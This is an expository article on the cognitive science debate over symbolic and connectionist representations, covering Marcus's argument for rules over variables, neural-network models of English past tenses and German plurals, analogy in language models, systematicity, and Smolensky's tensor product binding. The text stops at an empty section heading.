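# Symbolic versus continuous representations in cognition and AI: Marcus's case for algebraic structure and the arguments against it

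## What symbols, variables and vectors are

Cognitive scientists and AI researchers have two main accounts of how a mind or a machine could hold and use knowledge. On the symbolic account, thinking resembles running a computer program because it combines discrete tokens, such as words or the letters in an equation, by rule. On the connectionist account, knowledge lies in the strengths of the connections in an artificial neural network, a simplified model of the brain, and thinking is numerical activity spreading through those connections. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Connectionism* describes the symbolic account as the dominant one of the past forty years, and the extent of the connectionist challenge to it as hotly debated.

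Gary Marcus, a cognitive psychologist then at New York University, made the best-known case that the neural networks popular in the 1990s lacked something the mind has. He presented it in *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism* (1998) and the book *The Algebraic Mind* (2001). The book's title almost literally describes his view that people learn relations like those of school algebra, where x = y + 2 holds whatever number y stands for. Connectionists disputed the argument immediately, and today's language models, which are also neural networks, have since provided evidence for both sides.

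### Adding "-ing" by rule

Every English speaker can produce the "-ing" form of a verb, such as "walking" from "walk", even when the verb is new. Someone describing what Yeltsin might have done to Gorbachev can say "outgorbacheving", and anyone who learns that "blicket" is a verb knows straight away that "blicketing" is a form of it.

In *Relations between Variables*, the third chapter of his book, Marcus writes the rule for the progressive as the equation prog = stem + ing. A *symbol*, in this debate, is a discrete token that keeps its identity wherever it appears and can combine with others by rule. "Walk" and "ing" are both symbols. "Stem" is a *variable*, or placeholder, and "walk" is an *instance* that fills it. The temporary link between them is a *binding*. To get "walking", a system binds "walk" to the variable and then performs an *operation*, in this case joining two strings end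 to end. It can apply the same operation to another verb by binding that verb to the variable instead.

An *algebraic rule* is an operation defined over a variable. It applies in the same way to every instance of that variable. *Free generalisation* means extending a rule to any new instance, even one unlike the examples the learner has seen.

Computers represent variables with registers, small stores whose contents can change. The register corresponds to the variable, and its contents to the instance. Marcus gives the example of an 8-bit processor with a copy instruction. Because the instruction applies to whatever the register holds, it will copy 11111111 correctly even if no earlier string ended in a 1. By contrast, a lookup table that pairs 1 with Adam, 2 with Eve, 3 with Cain and 4 with Abel has no answer for 5, and Marcus does not count it as a rule.

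Some rules can apply to their own output. One such rule makes a sentence from a subject, a verb of thinking, the word "that" and another sentence. It turns "It's raining" into "She knows that it's raining", which it can then turn into "He believes that she knows that it's raining". *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025) uses this series to illustrate how a finite vocabulary yields unlimited sentences. This is *recursion*, which means building a structure by placing structures of the same kind inside it, with no fixed limit on depth.

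### The same task in a trained network

A neural network consists of *units* joined by connections. Each unit holds a number, called its activation, and each connection has a *weight*. To compute its activation, a unit multiplies each incoming activation by the connection's weight, adds the results and applies a simple function to the sum. Units are arranged in *layers*, with input units that represent the question, output units that represent the answer, and hidden units between them. The activations across a layer form a *vector*, an ordered list of numbers. Each number can usually take any value within a range, so the vector, unlike a string of letters, can change smoothly.

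The weights determine what the network computes. Marcus gives the example of a unit with two inputs, each either 0 or 1, that switches on when its weighted sum reaches 1. With both weights at 0.5, the unit switches on only when both inputs are 1, so it computes the logical function AND. With both weights at 1.0, either input is enough, so it computes OR. No pair of weights will make this unit compute "one or the other but not both", but a network with a hidden layer can. One hidden unit computes AND, another computes OR, and the output unit subtracts the first result from the second.

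Large networks have too many weights for anyone to set by hand. Instead, the weights start at random values and a learning procedure, most often *backpropagation*, adjusts them. The procedure compares the network's output for a given input with the correct answer. It then works backwards from the output layer, estimates how much each connection contributed to the error, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. Training repeats this many thousands of times. Marcus's central argument is about what networks fail to learn when trained this way.

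A network also needs a way to turn "walk" into numbers. A *local code* gives each item its own unit, such as one for "walk" and another for "jump". A *distributed code* represents each item as a pattern over shared units. One model of the past tense that Marcus describes has 14 units for the beginnings of syllables, 6 for the middles and 18 for the ends, and it represents "bid" by switching on three of them. Those 38 units cover 1,512 combinations. A local code would need a separate unit for each combination, and a new verb would need a new, untrained unit. The choice of code also affects which items the network treats as similar. If the units stand for sounds, the network will tend to respond to "cat" much as it does to "cab". If they stand for features such as having four legs, "cat" and "dog" will have similar representations.

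Kirov and Cotterell (2018), in *Recurrent Neural Networks in Linguistic Theory*, trained a network that produces "-ing" forms. They used 80 per cent of a set of 4,039 English verbs for training, and trained the network on four forms of each verb together. The input is the sequence of sounds in the stem, plus a marker for the form wanted, so the same weights produce "walking", "walked" and "walks". The network learns a vector of 300 numbers for each sound. One part processes the stem in order, and a second part uses the results to produce the answer sound by sound. The network starts with no built-in information about English phonology. After training, it got more than 99 per cent of the training forms right. For verbs kept out of training, Kirov and Cotterell report scores only for the past tense, where the network got 99.7 per cent of the regular verbs right.

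So this network does much more than store a table. It is much less clear whether anything inside it acts as the variable "stem". Kirov and Cotterell call its internal computations opaque, and they deliberately avoid the question of whether it uses rules, because they think any system that picks up systematic patterns may count as rule-governed. Marcus's definition is stricter, since it requires the operation to apply in the same way to every possible instance. The held-out verbs can't show whether the network does this, because they are ordinary English verbs made of sounds on which it had plenty of practice.

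Current language models mostly use a later design, the *transformer*. It cuts text into *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a vector. Unlike a network with one unit per word, a transformer usually receives an invented verb such as "blicket" as a few familiar fragments. A stack of layers then revises the vectors. Within each layer, *attention* moves information between positions. The network computes a query from the vector at one position, compares it with a key computed at each earlier position, and brings in content from those positions in proportion to how well they match. Griffiths and colleagues liken this to the way a computer looks up an address in memory, and some attention components do largely copy material from one place to another. The weights that produce queries, keys and content are the same at every position, so what the network learns to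 do with a word in one place can carry over to others. The network is trained to predict the next token, over trillions of tokens, and backpropagation adjusts its weights.

### Three separate questions

The question "symbolic or neural?" combines at least three questions: whether a system's codes are discrete or continuous, whether the system carries out operations over variables, and whether it learned that ability or had it from the start.

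The smallest network in *Relations between Variables* uses a continuous code but still performs an operation over a variable. It has one input unit connected to one output unit, and the output equals the input multiplied by the weight. With a weight of 1.0, the network copies any number it receives, including numbers that were not in its training data. With a weight of 2.0, it doubles them. The input unit works as a variable, its activation is the current instance, and the weight fixes an operation that treats all instances alike. The table of Adam, Eve, Cain and Abel, by contrast, has discrete entries but no operation over a variable. Evidence that brains or language models work with continuous vectors therefore doesn't settle whether they have operations over variables. Whether a code is local or distributed doesn't settle this either, since ordinary computers store the letter A as a pattern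 of eight bits, which is a distributed code for a symbol.

Marcus thought the word "symbol" a poor thing to fight over. If a unit switches on for "cat" wherever the word turns up, a generous definition makes that unit a symbol, and then nearly every network has some. In *Cognitive Architecture*, the book's opening chapter, he asks instead about symbol-manipulation, which he divides into three hypotheses:

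- The mind represents abstract relations between variables.
- It has recursively structured representations, which let it distinguish a book lying on a table from a table lying on a book.
- It represents individuals, such as Felix, separately from kinds, such as cats.

He is explicit that each hypothesis could be true while the others are false.

Whether a system is symbolic is a separate question from whether its structure is learned or built in. Symbolic systems can learn, and Marcus cites ACT-R and SOAR, two long-running symbolic models of human cognition, as systems that routinely do. A designer can also fix a network's weights in advance. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the success of networks with random starting weights encourages people who think the infant mind begins with little structure, but the link between connectionism and that view is far from clear-cut.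 Asking whether a network "can" follow a rule is similarly ambiguous, because some setting of the weights may carry out the rule perfectly even though training may never arrive at that setting. Marcus's 1998 argument is about training, and he grants that the networks he criticises could represent the rules in question.

### Replacing symbols, implementing them, or joining the two

The psychologist Steven Pinker and the linguist Alan Prince named the two main connectionist positions in 1988. *Eliminative connectionism* is the view that networks replace symbols and rules in explanations of the mind. On this view, "stem + ing" is a fair summary of what English speakers produce, but nothing in their heads corresponds to it. David Rumelhart and James McClelland held roughly this view in 1986, when they presented a network that learned past tenses. *Implementational connectionism* is the view that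 networks carry out symbols and rules. On this view, the brain is a network that is also a symbol processor at a more abstract level of description, and the task is to find out how neurons implement the symbols and rules. This idea is older than the dispute. In 1943, Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts showed how to assemble logical functions such as AND and OR from neuron-like parts.

A third option is the *hybrid* or neurosymbolic system, which joins a neural network to explicit symbolic operations. Marcus argued for hybrids in AI in *Why Robot Brains Need Symbols*, a 2018 Nautilus essay. He expected deep learning, which uses networks with many layers, to handle much of perception, and symbol-manipulation to play a vital role in abstract reasoning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that once hybrids exist, whether the brain processes symbols may turn out to be a matter of degree.

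It is hard to tell whether a network replaces a symbolic model or implements one. By the standard Marcus proposed in 1998, an eliminative connectionist has to show that a network performs the task and that it doesn't implement a symbolic model. An implementational connectionist has to show that the network's internal states map onto the steps of some reasonable symbolic procedure. The procedure has to be "reasonable" because researchers run their networks on ordinary computers, so every network trivially matches the symbolic program that simulates it.

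By 2001 Marcus had stopped using the labels "implementational" and "eliminative". People tended to read the first as "merely implementational", which he thought unfair to an important project, and few connectionists called themselves eliminative. The Nautilus essay nevertheless uses both terms to summarise the book.

Marcus accepted that some networks can carry out rules, though readers often take him to have denied it. He wrote in the preface to *The Algebraic Mind*, "I am not an anti-connectionist," and the copying network described above is his own example of a network that follows a rule. He argued more narrowly against layered networks that spread each variable over several units and learn by backpropagation or a similar procedure. He also said that he could not prove that the mind manipulates symbols, only show that the hypothesis fitted the facts and that the alternatives proposed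 so far did not.

### What a system computes and how

Much of the disagreement depends on a distinction that David Marr, a neuroscientist who studied vision, made between three levels at which a system can be explained. As Griffiths and colleagues describe them, the *computational* level covers what problem the system solves and what the ideal solution looks like. The *algorithmic* level covers the representations and steps the system uses to reach or approximate that solution. The *implementation* level covers the physical parts. For "-ing", the computational description is a mapping from each stem to that stem plus the ending. An algorithm for it might bind a variable and join two strings, or it might pass vectors through trained weights. Either could run on a silicon chip. Marr illustrated how little the material matters with a noughts-and-crosses player made of Tinkertoys, a children's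 construction set.

Few people dispute that "stem + ing" is correct at the computational level. Marcus's claim is about the algorithmic level, as is the most direct recent challenge to it. Griffiths and colleagues argue that symbolic systems describe the problems people have to solve, while neural networks give an increasingly complete account of how people approximate the solutions. Their main evidence is that networks now show behaviour that researchers once took as a sign of symbols in the human mind, such as combining familiar parts in new ways. This weakens the inference from behaviour to symbols, for people as well as machines, but it can't show that symbols are absent, because a network might produce the behaviour by implementing a symbolic system. Griffiths and colleagues accept this and expect the truth to lie somewhere between networks implementing symbolic systems and replacing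 them, so they want researchers to examine the networks' internal workings as well as their behaviour.

The evidence bears on three main arguments, which concern generalisation, compactness and robustness. Generalisation is about whether a network that has learned a rule from some instances will apply it to all the others. Compactness is about how few units, parameters or bits a scheme needs to cover a given range of structures or cases. Robustness means keeping correct behaviour under noise, damage, many repeated steps or changes that should not matter. Connectionists have long claimed the advantage in robustness, because a network that loses a few units usually becomes only a little less accurate.

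## The English past tense: one network, or a rule and a memory, from 1986

The dispute over networks and rules began with the English past tense. Most verbs add "-ed", which looks like a rule, but a minority are irregular, such as "sing", which becomes "sang", and "go", which becomes "went". Young children first use a few common verbs and mostly get them right, including irregular ones such as "came". Later they start saying "comed", and if an experimenter convinces them that "rick" is a verb, they will say "ricked". They then return to the correct irregular forms over several years. Psychologists call this a U-shaped curve, because performance on irregular verbs falls and then recovers. The usual explanation was that children discover a rule and at first apply it too widely.

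### The 1986 network

In 1986, Rumelhart and McClelland, in *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs*, reported a network that follows the same curve without being given a rule. They compared the network to a honeycomb. A rule can describe the regular pattern of the cells, but the pattern comes from balls of wax pressing against each other, and the rule isn't stored anywhere in the wax.

Rumelhart and McClelland first had to turn words of different lengths into patterns over a fixed set of units, so they cut each word into overlapping triples of sounds. "Came" has three: boundary-k-vowel, k-vowel-m and vowel-m-boundary. With 35 distinct sounds there are 42,875 possible triples, and a network with a unit for each would have needed about two billion connections. They therefore let each unit stand for a triple of sound features, such as a vowel between two consonants of the class that includes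 "k" and "m". They used 460 of these units for the stem, which was the input, and another 460 for the past tense, which was the output. Every input unit connects directly to every output unit, with no hidden layer. They also switched on most of the units for similar triples, so that learning about one verb would carry over to verbs that sound like it.

All the weights start at zero. If an output unit stays off when it should be on, the weights from the active input units go up by one. If it comes on when it should be off, they go down by one.

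A toy version with eight input and eight output units shows why this produces a U-shaped curve. It had to learn 18 pairs of patterns, 17 that followed a rule and one exception. Rumelhart and McClelland first trained it on the exception and one regular pair, and it learned both fairly well, as two unrelated pairs. They then trained it on all 18. After ten rounds it treated the exception as regular, because 17 of every 18 training pairs pushed the shared weights towards the rule. The exception began to have much effect on the weights only when the network had nearly stopped making errors on the regular pairs. After 500 rounds it got almost everything right.

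Rumelhart and McClelland trained the full network in the same two stages. They started with ten rounds on the ten most common verbs, eight of them irregular. They then added 410 more verbs, 334 of them regular, and continued for another 190 rounds. Performance on the common irregular verbs dropped as soon as they added the new verbs. For about 20 rounds, forms like "gived" were stronger than the correct ones, and then the correct ones recovered. By the end, the network made almost no errors on the 420 verbs.

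Like preschoolers, the network also tended to leave a verb unchanged in the past tense if it already ended in "t" or "d", as adults do with "hit".

### Pinker and Prince's objections

Pinker and Prince replied in 1988 with a long critique, which persuaded many linguists to dismiss neural networks. According to Kirov and Cotterell, Pinker and Prince estimated that the network preferred the correct past tense for only about 67 per cent of English verbs. Its errors were also unlike people's. It turned "mail" into "membled" and produced blends such as "ated", which add "-ed" to a form that is already irregular. It also turned "ping" into "pang", whereas people more often make the opposite mistake and treat an irregular verb as regular.

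The sound code also had faults. In Oykangand, an Australian language, "algal" means straight and "algalgal" means ramrod straight, but the two words contain exactly the same triples, so the network can't distinguish them. "Slit" and "silt" have no triples in common, and Rumelhart and McClelland had used this pair to show that their code distinguishes words. Pinker and Prince thought the code made the two words too different, since neighbouring sounds often change places as a language develops, as when English "brid" became "bird".

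They also argued that the U-shaped curve came from the training schedule. The network's errors began when its vocabulary suddenly changed from mostly irregular to mostly regular. Rumelhart and McClelland admitted that they had exaggerated the change, but pointed out that children's vocabularies do grow explosively at some stage. Pinker and Prince countered with records showing that the proportion of regular verbs in speech to children stays constant, and evidence that children's early vocabularies are not especially irregular.

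Their alternative combines a rule with an associative memory, which might itself be a network. The rule adds "-ed" to any verb stem, and the memory stores the irregular forms. The rule applies unless the memory supplies an irregular form, which blocks it.

On this account, a new verb's resemblance to known verbs should matter for irregular forms but not for regular ones. Sandeep Prasada and Pinker reported this pattern in 1993. The made-up verb "spling" sounds like "sing" and "ring", and people found "splang" more natural as its past tense than "nast" as the past tense of "nist". But they found "ploamphed" as natural as "plipped", although "ploamph" sounds like no English verb.

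### Marcus's comparison of 21 models

Researchers went on to build many more networks, most of them with hidden layers. In *Relations between Variables*, Marcus judged 21 models of the past tense and similar word endings against three facts about speakers:

- People add "-ed" to words that sound like no verb they know, as in "outgorbacheved".
- A default ending can be rare. Fewer than 10 per cent of German nouns take the plural "-s", but a German who has read two books by Thomas Mann has read "two Thomas Manns", not "two Thomas Männer".
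- "-ed" almost always goes on the stem. Children say "breaked" about ten times as often as "broked".

Networks that converted the sounds of a stem directly into those of its past tense did badly. Kim Plunkett and Virginia Marchman's 1993 network hardly ever added "-ed" to unfamiliar-sounding verbs when regular verbs made up less than half its vocabulary. It produced blends like "ated" 6.8 per cent of the time and errors like "eated" less than 1 per cent. In a sample of preschool children, blends came to less than 1 per cent and errors like "eated" to 4 per cent.

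Marcus traced these failures to the lack of a step that copies the stem. Without one, a network has to learn separately for each sound that it stays the same in the past tense, an example of his wider argument about how standard networks learn. The network also learns that past tenses often end in "-ed" and that "i" sometimes changes to another vowel. Nothing prevents it from making both changes at once and turning "nick" into "nucked". A rule that adds "-ed" to a copy of the stem can't make that mistake.

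Only three of the 21 models passed all three tests, and each had a separate route that copied the stem. Gert Westermann and Rainer Goebel based one on Pinker's theory, and Westermann later built another with two routes. Mary Hare, Jeffrey Elman and Kim Daugherty presented the third in 1995 as an alternative to rules. Marcus pointed out that it contains six ready-made connections that copy the stem into a final "clean-up" stage. That stage is also wired to suppress the regular form whenever the network has a strong irregular candidate, much as Pinker and Prince's memory blocks their rule. When Marcus and Justin Halberda rebuilt the model without its hidden layer, it worked just as well, but without the clean-up stage it made far more blends than people do.

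Several other models only choose a label, such as "add -ed", and something outside the network copies the stem and attaches the ending. Marcus concluded that networks did better the closer they came to the rule-and-memory account.

His comparison has gaps, though. Nobody had tested 13 of the 21 models on a rare default. Daugherty and Hare's 1993 network handled a rare default without a separate route for regular verbs, although half its answers for words with unfamiliar vowels were blends. A separate route didn't guarantee success either. Kirov and Cotterell note that Westermann and Goebel's model, which had one, never fully learned the irregular German verbs in its own training set.

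### The connectionist answer

Connectionists also disputed the evidence about how people learn and use the past tense. McClelland and Patterson argue that if "-ed" came from a symbolic rule, children should acquire it suddenly and apply it regardless of a verb's sound or meaning. Connectionist models predict gradual learning that is sensitive to both, and McClelland and Patterson report that researchers observe this.

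*Are we there yet?* (Corkery, Matusevych and Goldwater, 2019) describes experiments that the linguists Adam Albright and Bruce Hayes reported in 2003. People treated invented verbs differently depending on whether they sounded like real verbs that take "-ed" very reliably, contrary to what Prasada and Pinker had reported. But Albright and Hayes explained the difference with rules. Their computer model learns many rules, some broad and some narrow, and gives each a confidence score based on how well it works for known verbs. Graded judgements are therefore evidence against a single uniform rule for "-ed", but they don't favour networks over rules in general.

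Seidenberg and Plaut (2012), looking back after 25 years, thought it unclear which side had won the debate. But they thought the 1986 model had changed the study of language by drawing attention to the statistical patterns in what learners hear.

### Retests with newer networks

The design of Kirov and Cotterell's 2018 network avoids several of the 1988 objections. The network reads sounds in order, so "algal" and "algalgal" get different codes, while "slit" and "silt" share the vectors for their individual sounds. Pinker and Prince had also objected that a network for the past tense alone could not use patterns from elsewhere in the language, such as the ending of "walks", which varies with the preceding sound in much the same way as the ending of "walked". Kirov and Cotterell's network learned the past tense faster when they also trained it on other verb forms.

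The network got 95.1 per cent of the verbs kept out of training right, and it produced no blends like "ated". When it got an irregular verb wrong, it treated the verb as regular, as in "throwed". It made a few odd mistakes on regular verbs, such as "thun" for "thinned". Albright and Hayes's rule learner, trained on the same verbs, got every unseen regular verb right and every irregular verb wrong, including the irregular ones it had trained on. The network got 28.6 per cent of the unseen irregular verbs right, mostly ones related to verbs it had trained on, such as "withdrew" and "slung".

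Kirov and Cotterell also compared the network's probabilities for the past tenses of invented verbs with how often people had produced each form. The rank correlation, which would be 1 if the two orderings matched exactly, was 0.48 for regular forms and 0.45 for irregular ones. For the rule learner, the correlations were 0.35 and 0.36.

Corkery and colleagues found that these figures were unusually good. They trained 20 copies of the network from different random starting weights. All 20 learned the real verbs almost perfectly, but the correlation for regular forms varied from 0.15 to 0.56. They then treated 50 copies as 50 speakers and pooled their answers, which gave correlations of 0.45 for regular forms but only 0.19 for irregular ones. The older rule learner did best on six of eight measures of fit to human behaviour.

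The pooled network ranked irregular forms too highly. People preferred an irregular past tense for only one invented verb, "chind", which they left unchanged. The network ranked "chound" highest for that verb, and it also ranked irregular forms highest for verbs that people made regular. Stopping the training early improved the match with people, but the networks then got only 6.5 per cent of real irregular verbs right, so they were poor models of English speakers.

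The invented verbs in these comparisons were deliberately ordinary-sounding. As Corkery and colleagues acknowledge, a word like "outgorbacheved" would be a stricter test.

### German plurals

In English, the past-tense ending "-ed" is both the default and common, so the effects of these two properties can't be separated. They can be separated in German plurals, because nouns take "-e", "-(e)n", "-er", "-s" or no ending, and none of these covers a majority of nouns.

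In 1995, Marcus and colleagues asked 48 German speakers to rate plurals of 24 invented nouns. Half of the nouns, such as "Bral", rhymed with real words, and the rest, such as "Plaupf", did not. The "-s" plural got the top rating for two of the 12 rhyming nouns and seven of the 12 non-rhyming ones. It was the only ending that people liked better on non-rhyming nouns, and the researchers took it to be the default. They predicted that networks would fail here, since a network extends whichever pattern is most frequent.

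McCurdy, Goldwater and Lopez (2020), in *Inflecting when there's no majority*, gave the same nouns to 150 speakers and asked them to write the plurals themselves. They also trained 25 copies of Kirov and Cotterell's type of network on German nouns. The networks averaged 88.8 per cent on real nouns kept out of training. On the invented ones, people and networks chose these endings (per cent of answers):

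| Ending | People, rhyming nouns | People, odd nouns | Networks, rhyming nouns | Networks, odd nouns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| -e | 45.3 | 44.7 | 68.3 | 91.7 |
| -(e)n | 25.0 | 34.7 | 6.3 | 3.3 |
| -er | 17.4 | 6.7 | 21.7 | 2.7 |
| -s | 4.2 | 6.4 | 3.7 | 2.3 |

These results partly support Marcus and colleagues. People used "-s" more on odd nouns, but they still used it rarely, and "-(e)n" showed a larger increase, so "-s" does not look like the only default. McCurdy and colleagues suspect that the 1995 experiment inflated the ratings for "-s" because some of the test sentences presented the invented nouns as surnames, which always take "-s" in German.

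The prediction about networks held up much better. Among real nouns similar to the invented ones, "-e" is the most frequent ending, and the networks, unlike people, used it even more when a noun sounded odd. Part of the mismatch may come from the training data, which give one correct plural for each noun, whereas Germans hear regional variants. That could explain why people's answers were more varied, but it doesn't obviously explain why the networks used "-e" more on odd nouns.

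### Which objections from 1988 remain

Low accuracy, blends and the faulty sound code are no longer good reasons to reject neural networks. The objection that networks learn the wrong generalisations still holds in a narrower form, because newer networks don't handle unfamiliar words the way people do.

Pinker and Prince's objection about words that sound alike also still applies. "Write" becomes "wrote" but "right" becomes "righted", and a network that receives only sounds cannot tell the two verbs apart. Kirov and Cotterell consider this trivial, because an extra marker in the input would solve it and Pinker and Prince's proposed rule learner has the same limitation.

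The objection about children is more serious. Kirov and Cotterell kept the training verbs the same throughout, and their network showed no overall U-shaped curve. Its output for some individual verbs did swing back and forth. For "cling", it produced "clinged", then "clung", then "clinged" again before settling. Researchers have reported similar swings in children.

Finally, Pinker and Prince objected that the 1986 network could easily learn patterns found in no human language, such as reversing every word, so that "brag" becomes "garb". Kirov and Cotterell think their network could probably learn such patterns too, but leave open how easily.

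### Rule or analogy in language models

Language models might form new words by rule or by *analogy*, that is, by comparing a new word with stored words and treating it like the most similar ones. Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues (2024), in *Derivational Morphology Reveals Analogical Generalization in Large Language Models*, tried to find out which by studying nouns that English forms by adding "-ity" or "-ness" to adjectives. Adjectives ending in "-able" almost always take "-ity", as in "availability", and those ending in "-ish" almost always take "-ness", as in "selfishness". Adjectives ending in "-ive" or "-ous" can take either.

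They studied GPT-J, a language model from 2021 whose training text is public, and fitted two simpler models to the relevant words in that text. One was Albright and Hayes's rule learner. The other stores every example and picks the ending whose examples have the greatest total similarity to the new word. All three models then chose endings for 200 invented adjectives. For GPT-J, the researchers compared two complete nouns and counted the one it gave the higher probability as its choice. Since both nouns already contained the adjective, the experiment tests how a model selects an ending. It does not test whether the model can copy an arbitrary stem, which was Marcus's main concern.

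For adjectives in "-able" and "-ish", the rule learner and the analogy model made identical choices, and GPT-J nearly always agreed. The two models differed slightly on the variable endings, "-ous" and "-ive". For "-ous", the best analogy model matched GPT-J 70.3 per cent of the time and the best rule model 65.7 per cent. For "-ive", the figures were 68.8 and 66.2 per cent, which was not a statistically reliable difference.

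The models can form different nouns from the same invented adjective, such as "pepulative". The rule learner adds "-ity", following a rule for words ending in "-tive". The best analogy model adds "-ness" because it gives more weight to common words, and "manipulativeness" occurs 1,544 times in the training text, against 26 for "manipulativity". GPT-J also added "-ness".

Hofmann and colleagues also looked for a rule-and-memory system inside GPT-J. If a rule builds "selfishness" afresh each time, the word's frequency in training should not matter. But GPT-J made more confident predictions for frequent nouns than for rare ones with all ten adjective endings they examined, including the most regular. They conclude that GPT-J handles none of these endings by rule. The result is good evidence that GPT-J stores more than the exceptions, but weaker evidence against rules altogether, because a system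 could store familiar nouns and still use a rule for new ones.

People also seem to rely on analogy, but of a different kind. Hofmann and colleagues asked 22 native English speakers to choose endings for the same invented adjectives. An analogy model that counts each known word once, however common it is, matched their choices best. It agreed with the majority for 76 per cent of the "-ive" adjectives and 64 per cent of those in "-ous". The rule learner, also counting each word once, scored 72 and 56 per cent, GPT-J 63.2 and 50.3 per cent, and GPT-4, a larger model from 2023, only 44 and 40 per cent. Hofmann and colleagues attribute the language models' poor scores to the weight these models give to frequent words, and argue that people ignore how common known words are when they judge a word they have never seen.

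## Systematic thought and the cost of storing structure in vectors, 1988 to 2001

In 1988, the year of Pinker and Prince's critique, the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn published a broader attack on connectionism, *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*. They asked how a network could represent a whole thought, rather than focusing on the past tense. They pointed out that anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John, and called this property *systematicity*. In their view, it shows that thoughts have parts, much as sentences have words.

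Connectionists replied with several ways of storing structured thoughts as vectors. All of them work to some extent, but each either needs a great many units or loses some accuracy.

### The argument from systematicity

Fodor and Pylyshyn illustrated systematicity with a phrase book. A traveller can memorise the entry for "Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat" and not know how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Native speakers don't have gaps like this. Fodor and Pylyshyn believed the same is true of thought, even in animals. They were prepared to bet that an animal that can learn to choose a picture of a square larger than a triangle can generally also learn to choose a picture of a triangle larger than a square.

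Their argument runs as follows:

1. Thought is systematic. It is also *productive*, which means that there is no limit in principle to the number of different thoughts a person can have.
2. Symbol structures explain both facts. If "John", "loves" and "the girl" are separate symbols with stable meanings, a mind that can combine them in one order can combine them in the other, and it can go on making new combinations indefinitely.
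3. A connectionist network has no such structures. If one unit stands for "John loves the girl" and another for "the girl loves John", the labels share words but the units have nothing in common. A network could easily have one and lack the other.
4. An engineer can wire a network to work as a symbolic computer. The network then explains how the hardware works, while the symbols still explain the thinking.
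5. Connectionism is therefore either a false theory of the mind or a theory of how the brain implements symbols.

Rumelhart and McClelland had already rejected the claim about productivity, because people can barely understand sentences such as "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved". Fodor and Pylyshyn attributed this difficulty to limited memory, but they didn't want their case to depend on that explanation. Systematicity is a safer premise because it concerns short, ordinary sentences.

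Fodor and Pylyshyn argue that connectionists would describe systematicity, but not explain it, by choosing to include a unit for "the girl loves John" in every network that has one for "John loves the girl". Connectionist theory would still need a mechanism that makes every mind systematic.

The second step of the argument assumes that words and concepts keep roughly the same meaning from one thought to another. Paul Smolensky, a cognitive scientist at the University of Colorado, had questioned this and suggested that a network would represent coffee differently in a can, on a tree and with a man. Fodor and Pylyshyn accept that idioms such as "kick the bucket" are exceptions, but argue that reasoning needs stable meanings. For example, if turtles are slower than rabbits and rabbits are slower than Ferraris, it follows that turtles are slower than Ferraris only if "slower than" means the same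 thing both times. This reply is good for relations and logic but weaker for a noun like "coffee", which could have a stable core of meaning plus details that vary with context.

### Why adding word vectors loses order

The third step attracted the most replies. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, pointed out that connectionists had made many attempts to represent structure, so the absence of structure could not be the main point of disagreement.

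The simplest way to represent a sentence as a vector is to add the vectors of its words. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, illustrate this with two-number vectors. If "dogs" is [2.0, −0.3] and "jump" is [0.6, 1.8], then "dogs jump" is [2.6, 1.5]. But a sum is the same in any order, so "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" get the same vector, as do the expressions "4 − 7" and "7 − 4".

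One remedy is to have separate codes for cats as subject and cats as object. Fodor and Pylyshyn considered a scheme of this kind, in which "John loves Mary" becomes a set of features: John-subject, loves and Mary-object. But John-subject and John-object are then unrelated features that happen to have similar names, so systematicity is again unexplained. The scheme also fails for longer thoughts, because "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally" has the same features as "John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary".

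More specific features, such as "John as the lover of Mary", would separate the two thoughts, but the scheme would then need about as many features as there are sentences. Fodor and Pylyshyn mention the psychologist George Miller's estimate that English has roughly as many well-formed twenty-word sentences as there have been seconds in the history of the universe. A language needs only a vocabulary and some rules for combining words to form all of its sentences.

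### Binding with tensor products

The best-known connectionist answer is Smolensky's *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (1990), which began as a response to Fodor and Pylyshyn. Smolensky treats a structure as a set of *fillers*, such as "cats", each paired with a *role*, such as "subject". Each filler and each role has a vector. To bind a filler to a role, the network multiplies every number in the filler's vector by every number in the role's vector, which gives a grid of numbers called the *tensor product* of the two vectors. The network then adds up the grids for all the pairs to get a *tensor product representation*. A structure with fillers f₁, f₂ and so on in roles r₁, r₂ and so on becomes f₁⊗r₁ + f₂⊗r₂ + …, where ⊗ stands for the tensor product.

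Marcus works through a small example in *Relations between Variables*. The vector for John is 110, and the vector for the role of agent, the one who acts, is 011. The tensor product is a three-by-three grid:

| | agent: 0 | agent: 1 | agent: 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **John: 1** | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **John: 1** | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **John: 0** | 0 | 0 | 0 |

No single unit in the grid stands for "John as agent", and the same nine units can hold any other binding.

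Suppose that John loves Mary, that Mary's vector is 101, and that the role of patient, the one affected, is 110. The grid for Mary as patient has the rows 110, 000 and 110. Adding it to John's grid gives:

| | column 1 | column 2 | column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **row 1** | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| **row 2** | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **row 3** | 1 | 1 | 0 |

If Mary loves John instead, the second and third rows swap. So, unlike a plain sum of word vectors, this code preserves who loves whom.

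To find out who fills a role, the network has to undo the multiplication, a step Smolensky calls *unbinding*. This requires a vector that gives 1 when combined with that role and 0 when combined with any other role in use. Combining two vectors means multiplying their matching numbers and adding the results. 001 works for the agent role because it gives 1 with 011 and 0 with 110. Combining 001 with each row of the grid picks out the third column, 110, which is John. For the patient role, 100 picks out the first column, 101, which is Mary.

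Smolensky proved that unbinding is exact whenever the role vectors in use are *linearly independent*, meaning that none of them is a sum of scaled copies of the others. A simpler procedure unbinds each role with its own vector, but the answer is a mixture unless the role vectors are at right angles to each other. In the example they are not, so unbinding the agent with its own vector, 011, gives 321, which is two parts John and one part Mary.

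Smolensky also showed that vectors can support operations on symbol structures. The programming language Lisp builds data out of nested pairs and has operations that take the first part of a pair, take the second part, or join two parts into a new pair. In his scheme, the exact counterpart of each operation is a fixed transformation of the whole vector. A network can also check in a single step whether a given symbol occurs anywhere in a tree.

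### Whether tensor products meet the challenge

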